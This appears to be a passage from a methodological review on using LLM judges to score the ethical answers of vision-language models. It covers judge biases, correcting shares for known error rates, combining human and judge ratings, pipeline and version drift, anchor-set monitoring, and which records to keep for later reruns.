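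An evaluator can test a judge by changing the image and keeping the text the same. If the verdict doesn't change when it should, the judge may have ignored the image or failed to perceive the change. To distinguish these, the evaluator should also ask the judge what the image shows. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found judges that described an image correctly when asked, but accepted a plausible response that contradicted the image.

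Irrelevant images cause the opposite problem. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) found that images made judges' verdicts about figurative language less stable, even though the guidelines said to disregard the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) includes a useful control, a blank image, which separates the effect of having any image from the effect of what it shows.

*MJ1* (2026) proposes a judge that describes the images, splits each response into claims, checks each claim against the description and then gives a score. This should catch factual errors, but it could miss a callous answer whose claims about the picture are all true.

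Park and colleagues tested their verifier's labels by changing the models' inputs. When the verifier labelled an explanation as relying on the image, they replaced the image with a grey patch and had the model rate the case again. The rating changed by at least one point in only 31% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. The verifier may have labelled these explanations correctly, but the explanations often did not accurately reflect what had determined the rating.

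### Shared biases, leniency and repeated calls

A model used as a judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, describe this preference and a more serious problem that arises when developers use the judge to improve the system it will later score. They used an automated judge to reorder the results of search systems, then scored the new results with the same judge. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with the judge, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. A company that trained a model on a judge's ethics ratings and then published that judge's score for the model would have the same problem.

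Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for judging, or using several judges and leaving out the vote of any judge related to the model under test. Park and colleagues looked for favouritism by comparing GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 as verifiers. Each model scored higher under the verifier from its own family, by 0.012 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. These differences are too small to matter, but the comparison can't detect a bias that both verifiers share.

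A model judge can also agree with human raters for reasons that differ from theirs. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected labels and reasons from people and models for 500 written ethics items. The models often matched the majority label but weighted considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping differently from people. A judge that failed MAGMA's answer about the old lady only because "burden" is an insult would agree with the human raters on that item, but might pass a politely worded refusal to help her.

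A judge that is equally lenient towards every model changes the models' scores but not their order. Yang and colleagues argue similarly that missed cases largely cancel out in comparisons between groups. This holds only if the judge misses the same share of cases in each group, and their own results cast doubt on that. The Chinese models advanced the government's narrative 3.2 times as often as the others according to Claude Opus 4.7, but 1.6 times as often according to GPT-5.5. The two judges had missed almost the same share of cases in the human-rated sample, so the errors of at least one of them probably depend on which model it is judging.

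Repeated calls to the same judge remove only the errors that vary from call to call, as when one person rates an item twice, so five calls are not equivalent to five independent raters. Different judges can also share errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a kappa of 0.8 on 5,000 of Park and colleagues' explanations, while GPT-4o's kappa with people was 0.61. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

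### Correcting for known error rates

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, she can correct the share of answers that it calls ethical. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Sensitivity* is the share of ethical answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of unethical answers that it fails. The answers it passes are a mixture of ethical ones and unethical ones that it missed:

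share passed = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 and passes 70% of answers, the corrected share of ethical answers is (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. The correction is small only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would fail about 71 ethical ones and pass about 57 unethical ones. If it had passed 40% of the answers, the corrected share would be about 29%.

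The correction makes a large difference for Yang and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.7 to identify responses that advance the government's narrative. It flagged 10.9% of all responses. In the human-rated sample, its sensitivity was 0.44 and its specificity 0.98, so the corrected share is about 21%. Yang and colleagues do describe their rates as lower bounds.

### Combining human and judge ratings

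Evaluators must estimate the judge's error rates from a human-rated sample, which adds uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 5,200 answers and people rate a random 200 of them. The judge passes 135 of the 150 answers that people call ethical and 10 of the 50 they call unethical. It also passes 70% of the other 5,000.

The evaluator could use the 200 human ratings alone, which give 75%. A better method starts from this figure and uses the judge to correct for an unusual sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version called PPI++ (the letters PPI stand for prediction-powered inference):

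estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the other answers − judge's share in the sample)

The judge passed 72.5% of the sample but 70% of the other answers, so the sample was probably a little better than the rest. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and is close to 0 for a useless judge. Here the best value is about 0.63, so the estimate is 75 + 0.63 × (70 − 72.5), or 73.4%.

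| Method | Estimated share of ethical answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | ±1.3 points, ignoring its errors |
| Judge corrected for its error rates | 71% | ±7 points |
| 200 human ratings alone | 75% | ±6 points |
| Human and judge ratings combined | 73% | ±4.5 points |

The combined estimate is as precise as about 360 human ratings. The error-rate correction is slightly less precise than using the human ratings alone, but the evaluator can reuse the same error rates for other models if the judge treats them all alike. The combined method needs human ratings of each model's answers, so it is safer when a judge might favour some models.

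### When both methods fail

The error-rate correction is unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the formula divides by 0.1, so one extra percentage point in the judge's share changes the result by ten points. The combined method handles such a judge better by giving it almost no weight, but then the judge adds almost nothing to the human ratings.

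Small samples also make corrected figures unreliable. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 human-rated cases for each of two conditions, and the corrected difference between them could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity was based on three cases, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero. A corrected share can also fall below zero when the judge flags very few responses. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 1.6% of the non-Chinese models' responses to English prompts, which is less than the 1.9% it would flag by mistake if there were nothing to find, so the corrected share is slightly negative.

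*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in automated customer transactions. It points out that a failure rate of 0% from a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people also check. For example, an ethics judge that never objects to tied hands would report no problem, no matter how many teachers the model encouraged.

A judge's error rates on one set of answers may not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, then applied them to 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs of comments written by two people, but the 164 did not. The researchers say that assuming the same error rates for these pairs is plausible but untested. The combined method has the same weakness if the human-rated answers are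 not a random sample of those the judge rates.

Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are ethical and the judge is right about every one, but each answer in the calibration sample has only one human rating, and these ratings are right only 80% of the time. The raters will label 77% of the answers ethical, and with a large sample both methods will lower the judge's accurate estimate of 95% to 77%. Using the majority of five ratings for each answer in the sample would raise the result to about 90%.

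## How scores change when the evaluation pipeline changes

A judge's error rates measured in March may no longer hold in September. Suppose a team scores a vision-language model at 78 in March and its successor at 70 in September. The successor may be worse, or the team may have changed the judge, prompt, items or raters. *Pipeline drift* is a change in scores caused by the evaluation rather than the model under test.

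### Models, prompts and software

A model name can be an alias, which the vendor can point at a different model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied 12 models that marked student essays and found that several of their names were aliases. To detect a switch, Sunkavalli had every model score the same 12 essays at three points during data collection. In one of these checks, all 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 failed because the provider had cut off access to it partway through the study.

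Running a model on one's own computers prevents this but leaves room for mistakes. In the MORALISE preprint, Lin and colleagues list identical scores for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on nine of the 13 topics, and scores exactly one item apart on each of the other four. Two different models would rarely match so closely. The team may have loaded one model under both names or made a copying error, or the match may be a coincidence. A saved *hash* of the model files, a short code that changes if the files change, would show whether the two runs used the same model.

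Changing a judge's prompt can change a score more than any plausible change in the tested model. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined a judge that checks whether a database query answers a user's question. People considered 192 of 234 queries (82%) sound, but the judge passed only about 21%, calculated from the published error rates. The judge's prompt included a preview of each query's results, and the judge often wrongly concluded that the query should have excluded unfamiliar codes that appeared there. When the researchers removed the preview, the same judge passed about 87% of the same queries.

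With the new prompt, the judge's agreement with people rose from a kappa of 0.04 to 0.37, but its main error changed from rejecting sound queries (77% of them) to accepting faulty ones (about 60%). Three other prompts that Liu and colleagues tried had a similar effect. Correcting the new scores with the old error rates would therefore make them less accurate.

The script that reads a model's answers can also change the model's score. Lin and colleagues limit each answer to 64 tokens. Suppose a model gives the right letter on 90% of items, and an update makes it write an explanation before the letter on a tenth of all items. If those explanations use up the 64 tokens, the script finds no verdict. Counting these answers as wrong would lower the score to about 81%, even though the model's judgements are the same. Rabby and colleagues record answers without a clear verdict as "undecided", which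 would make the cause easier to spot.

Image resizing is easy to overlook because the saved photograph stays the same. Suppose new software reduces the maximum image width from 2,000 pixels to 500. A dog behind a car window that was 60 pixels wide would now be 15 pixels wide, and the model might detect only a parked car. A verdict of "not morally wrong" would then be reasonable for the image the model received.

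### Items and raters

The choice of items can change a judge's apparent quality. Liu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.04 on a sample drawn mainly from queries the judge had flagged. On 200 queries chosen at random, the same judge with the same prompt had a kappa of 0.42. A team that switched from random queries to mostly flagged ones would see agreement fall sharply even if the judge had not changed.

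The size of a published dataset can be uncertain. Rabby and colleagues describe MORALISE as having 2,528 images, while Lin and colleagues report 2,481 image-text pairs. The preprint and the conference version both give 2,481, so the dataset did not shrink between them. The preprint's percentages for the 13 topics also fit topic sizes that add up to 2,481.

The totals most likely differ because the two groups counted differently. Rabby and colleagues tested their models on 1,264 images without captions, exactly half their total of 2,528, so they may have counted each image once with its caption and once without. Lin and colleagues can't have counted that way, because their total of 2,481 is odd.

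A difference of 47 items between two evaluation sets is enough to change a ranking. A model that is right on 2,222 of 2,481 items scores 89.6%. If a set of 2,528 items contained all 2,481, the model could score anywhere from 87.9% to 89.8% on it, depending on its answers to the other 47. That range is wider than the 0.2 points that separate some of the leading models on MORALISE.

Roger and colleagues' dataset shows how a change of items and raters can look like a change of opinion. Between the first and second rounds, the team set aside the "unclear" items and recruited new volunteers. The share of unclear items fell from nearly a third to under 5%, but among the items that were kept, the number of unclear ones rose from none to 34.

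If both groups rated the ten test items, their ratings could have shown whether the new volunteers judged differently from the old ones. However, there were only about 15 new volunteers to compare with the first 50. On an item that divides people evenly, the difference between groups of these sizes has a margin of error of about 29 percentage points, so a difference on a single item would have had to be very large to be convincing.

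Roger and colleagues also promised regular updates to the dataset as more volunteers took part. These updates improve the labels, but they can also change a model's score. Suppose two more volunteers rate each of the 322 items that had one rating, and every rater is right 80% of the time. Both new raters would disagree with the original rater on 16% of these items, which would change about 52 labels, or 6.5% of the dataset. Each update therefore needs a version number, and models should be compared on the same version.

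### Crossing old and new

To find the cause of a change in scores, an evaluator can have both the old and the new judge score both the old and the new model's answers. For the team whose score fell from 78 to 70, the results might be:

| | Old model's answers | New model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 78 | 77 |
| New judge | 71 | 70 |

Replacing the judge lowers the score by seven points on either set of answers, and replacing the model lowers it by one point under either judge. The change of judge therefore accounts for seven of the eight points lost when both are replaced.

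The effect of changing the judge can depend on which model's answers it scores. If the new judge had given the new answers 66, the total drop would be 12 points. Changing the judge would lower the score by seven points on the old answers and 11 on the new ones, while changing the model would lower it by one point under the old judge and five under the new one. The new judge would be especially hard on the new model's answers, perhaps because it detects a fault that the old judge missed or because it penalises the new model's style. Averaging the two estimates would hide this, so the evaluator should publish all four scores and have people rate some of the answers on which the judges disagree.

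If the old judge is no longer available, its saved verdicts still provide the score of 78. The new judge can score both sets of answers, which gives 71 for the old answers and 70 for the new ones. With these three scores, we can attribute seven points of the drop to the change of judge and one point to the change in answers, but we can't tell how the old judge would have scored the new answers.

Evaluators can use the same method for any other part of the pipeline. They can test a new parser on saved answers, without running the model again. If several parts have changed, evaluators can replace them one at a time and record the score after each step. The order can affect how much of the change each part seems to cause, so repeating the steps in reverse order is a useful check.

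### Whether newer judges are harsher

Dietz and colleagues list changes in judge models over time as a threat to valid evaluation, because a judge can get better or worse. To test the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, Zhang and Yang (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 2026) had consecutive versions of three openly available models score the same research proposals.

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set of proposals, but on a broader set the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 was more lenient on average than version 3.1, but its scoring broke down, and it gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

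If someone had used Mistral to select the best 30% of proposals, changing versions would have replaced 59% of the selection. When Zhang and Yang had the same version score the proposals twice, about 45% of the selection changed, so the new version accounts for only about 14 points. For Gemma, changing versions replaced only 39% of the selection, but about 35 points of that exceeded the change from rescoring with the same version. Evaluators can't separate the effect of a new version from a judge's ordinary inconsistency unless they run the same version twice.

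Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each kind of change. If every score moves by about the same amount, the evaluator can subtract the difference. Subtraction would not work for Gemma 4, which scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. When the order changes like this, the evaluator has to rescore everything with the new judge. When a judge gives nearly everything the same score, as Mistral did, the evaluator should not use it for that task.

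The Mistral judge still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the variation in its scores. An ethics judge could likewise describe correctly what is cruel about an answer and then give it the same 4 out of 5 as every other answer. Counting how often it gave each score would reveal a problem that reading a few of its explanations would not.

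Sunkavalli also found changes in both directions. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting data. The table gives the results for 977 Portuguese essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. The measure of agreement is a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Change of judge | Average score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
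| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Better |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Worse |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Slightly worse |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Better |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

One registered hypothesis predicted "silent drift", in which a new version becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with people stays the same. The data refuted it, since agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. "Silent drift" could also mean that a company changes a model without announcing it, and this result doesn't rule that out.

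Whether a team notices drift also depends on how it measures agreement. Most of these judges already marked lower than people did, so a harsher version moved further from the human scores and its weighted kappa fell. Correlation is not affected by such a shift. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average score fell by 133 points while the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so a team that monitored only correlation would have missed the drop.

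### Anchor sets

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of items and human labels that the judge rescores periodically. For an ethics judge, each anchor would be an image, a question and an answer that people have already rated. A new version of the tested model can't affect the judge's scores on these items, so a lasting change in those scores suggests that the judge or its prompt has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this idea in a monitor for companies that evaluate a product continuously. A strong judge scores a sample of the product's answers, and the monitor raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen. After every fifth live answer, the judge also rescores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. The monitor compares the gap between the judge's score and the human score for that anchor with the average gap at the start.

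The monitor accumulates the evidence like the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the judge has changed. For a bet that the judge has become harsher, each anchor changes the total as follows:

new total = old total × (1 + bet × (starting gap − current gap))

The gaps are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the size of the bet depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the total doesn't tend to grow. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that it *ever* reaches 100 is then at most 1%. For the assistant replies in the experiments, Li ran ten bets at once, one in each direction for each of five qualities. The chance that any of them would reach 100 by luck was therefore at most 10%, however often somebody checked.

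If the judge becomes harsher by a tenth of the scale, the rescaled gap falls by 0.05. With a bet of 1, each anchor then multiplies the total by 1.05, so the total passes 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 live answers. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so the time to an alarm varies too.

The usual alternative is to compare the most recent anchors with the starting gap and raise an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. However, the test is repeated after every anchor, which increases the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Successive tests on a rolling window are not independent, because they share most of their data, but repetition still caused many false alarms in Li's runs where nothing had changed. They occurred in 75% of the runs on assistant replies and 67% of those on summaries.

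#### Deciding what changed

A harsher judge lowers the scores of live answers as well as anchors, so it can set off the product alarm first. Li's rule therefore allows the anchors extra time, called the guard window:

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | No change |
| The product alarm goes off, and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the window | The product changed |
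| The anchor alarm goes off alone, before the product alarm, or within the window after it | The judge changed |

Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the rule detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test because the new judge was mostly more lenient and only falling scores trigger the product alarm.

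A harder test used the same judge with a new prompt, with an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. With a guard window of 300 answers, the rule attributed the change in scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies. On summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more, it did so in all 120 runs.

In half of those runs the product had also become worse, and "judge" still counted as the correct verdict. Li's reason is that nobody can rely on the product's score until the judge is recalibrated. That is sensible, but a verdict of "judge" doesn't rule out a problem with the product. A vision-language model could start giving callous advice in the same week that its judge changed, and the verdict would still be only "judge".

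The method also needs enough anchors. In a test with an artificially harsher judge, Li used 50 anchors and scored one after every 20 live answers, with a guard window of 50. Although only the judge had changed, the rule identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on assistant replies and 58 of 60 on summaries.

#### How many anchors to use

The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. In Sunkavalli's study, the difference between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of between 47 and 104 points. With a standard deviation of 80, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 18 points, so a shift of 133 points would be obvious but one of 19 would not. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would usually be enough to detect four of the five version changes, but that detecting the smallest would take about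 100.

Labels such as "ethical" and "unethical" carry less information than a score out of 1,000. Suppose a new judge reverses 5% of the labels, all from "ethical" to "unethical". On 200 anchors, there would be about ten reversals. If reversals were equally likely either way, all ten would go in the same direction only about 0.2% of the time. On 20 anchors, there would be about one reversal, which is no evidence of a general shift.

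The anchors should also resemble the items that the judge normally scores. For Gemma, scores on Zhang and Yang's anchors shifted by 0.30 standard deviations, while scores on the other proposals shifted by 0.11. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the anchors understated the shift, at 0.45 instead of 0.73. An average over all anchors can also hide a change confined to one topic. If a judge became more lenient only about euthanasia, and ten of 200 anchors concerned euthanasia, the other 190 would dilute the change. An ethics test needs enough anchors on each important topic to examine that topic separately.

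These three studies of changing judges used assistant replies and summaries, research proposals, and student essays. None used images or moral labels, so the size of their shifts doesn't show how much an ethics judge's scores would change. Park and colleagues' comparison of verifiers on MM-SCALE is more relevant because it used moral scenarios with images, but the verifiers made no moral judgements themselves.

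The reasoning behind crossed comparisons and anchors applies to any kind of item. For images, the evaluator also has to keep the resized file fixed, or the effect of a software update could be mistaken for a change in the judge.

### When anchors age

Anchors are reliable only if the human labels remain a good standard. Suppose the anchor set includes the teacher who ties a left-handed child's hand to the desk, and raters in her town labelled the model's approval "ethical". Years later, the town considers the practice cruel. If a new judge labels the answer unethical, the monitor will flag drift. The judge has changed, but it now agrees with the town, and the old label is out of date.

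The opposite failure, in which the town's views change but the judge stays the same, triggers no alarm because the judge still matches the old labels perfectly. Li acknowledges that anchors can become outdated and suggests relabelling them periodically, but did not test how often this is necessary.

When a dataset is relabelled, new raters may disagree with the old labels because norms have changed or because the raters come from a different group. An evaluator can separate these explanations by recruiting new raters in the same way as before and also inviting some of the original raters back. If the returning raters' answers have shifted in the same direction as the newcomers', norms have probably changed, whereas if only the newcomers differ, the makeup of the group is the more likely cause. Either difference has to be larger than the inconsistency normally seen when people answer the same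 question twice.

Evaluators should keep the old labels when they add new ones. They can then score the old and new judges against both sets of labels, and see how much of a change in scores comes from the judges and how much from the labels. The old labels are also worth keeping because a shift in opinion doesn't make the new ones right.

Anchors can also become less useful once their dataset is public, because later models may be trained on the items and then recognise them. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of their proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. A judge that has memorised an anchor's published label could agree with it while judging unfamiliar answers differently. Keeping some anchors private lets researchers check for this, because a judge that does better on the public ones has probably seen them.

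### What to keep for a later rerun

Nobody can run a crossed comparison on answers that the team has deleted. Saving the following records makes it possible to repeat an evaluation or find out why the result has changed:

| Record | Later use |
|---|---|
| Images in the form the model received | Detect a change in resizing |
| Numbered list of items, with every exclusion | Score the same set again |
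| Model names, dates and, where possible, hashes | Check which model produced each answer |
| Prompts, temperature, token limit and software versions | Send the same request again |
| Raw answers from the tested model | Apply a new judge or parser to them |
| Raw outputs from the judge | Separate a parser change from a judge change |
| Individual ratings, with rater codes, dates and instructions | Rebuild the labels and compare groups of raters |
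| Anchors, their human labels and the judge's first scores | Measure later drift |

Raw outputs matter because processing discards information. Sunkavalli's judges sometimes gave a score of 100 on a scale that allowed only multiples of 40. Sunkavalli used a fixed rule to change this to 80, but also kept the original score so another researcher could apply a different rule. Zhang and Yang released all 14,882 of their judge responses, along with the random seeds and a script that regenerates their tables. They also published hashes of their prompts, settings and analysis code, recorded before each stage, so others can check that they didn't change these after seeing the results.

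Copyright can prevent a team from publishing its items. Sunkavalli wasn't allowed to redistribute one collection of essays, so the release contained the scores, the official essay numbers and a script that checks whether a reader has the right file. The same method would work for photographs from sites such as Pinterest and Reddit, although the team should also keep a private copy in case the originals disappear. To protect raters' privacy, Roger and colleagues planned to replace Discord user IDs with hashes before publication, which still shows which ratings came from the same person.

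Evaluators cannot restore a hosted model from an archive after its company withdraws it. Some hosted models also restrict which settings evaluators can change. For example, Lin and colleagues could not set the temperature of o4-mini, so they ran it with its default settings. An evaluator planning to compare scores over several years should therefore also run a judge whose files anyone can download, and keep a copy of those files.
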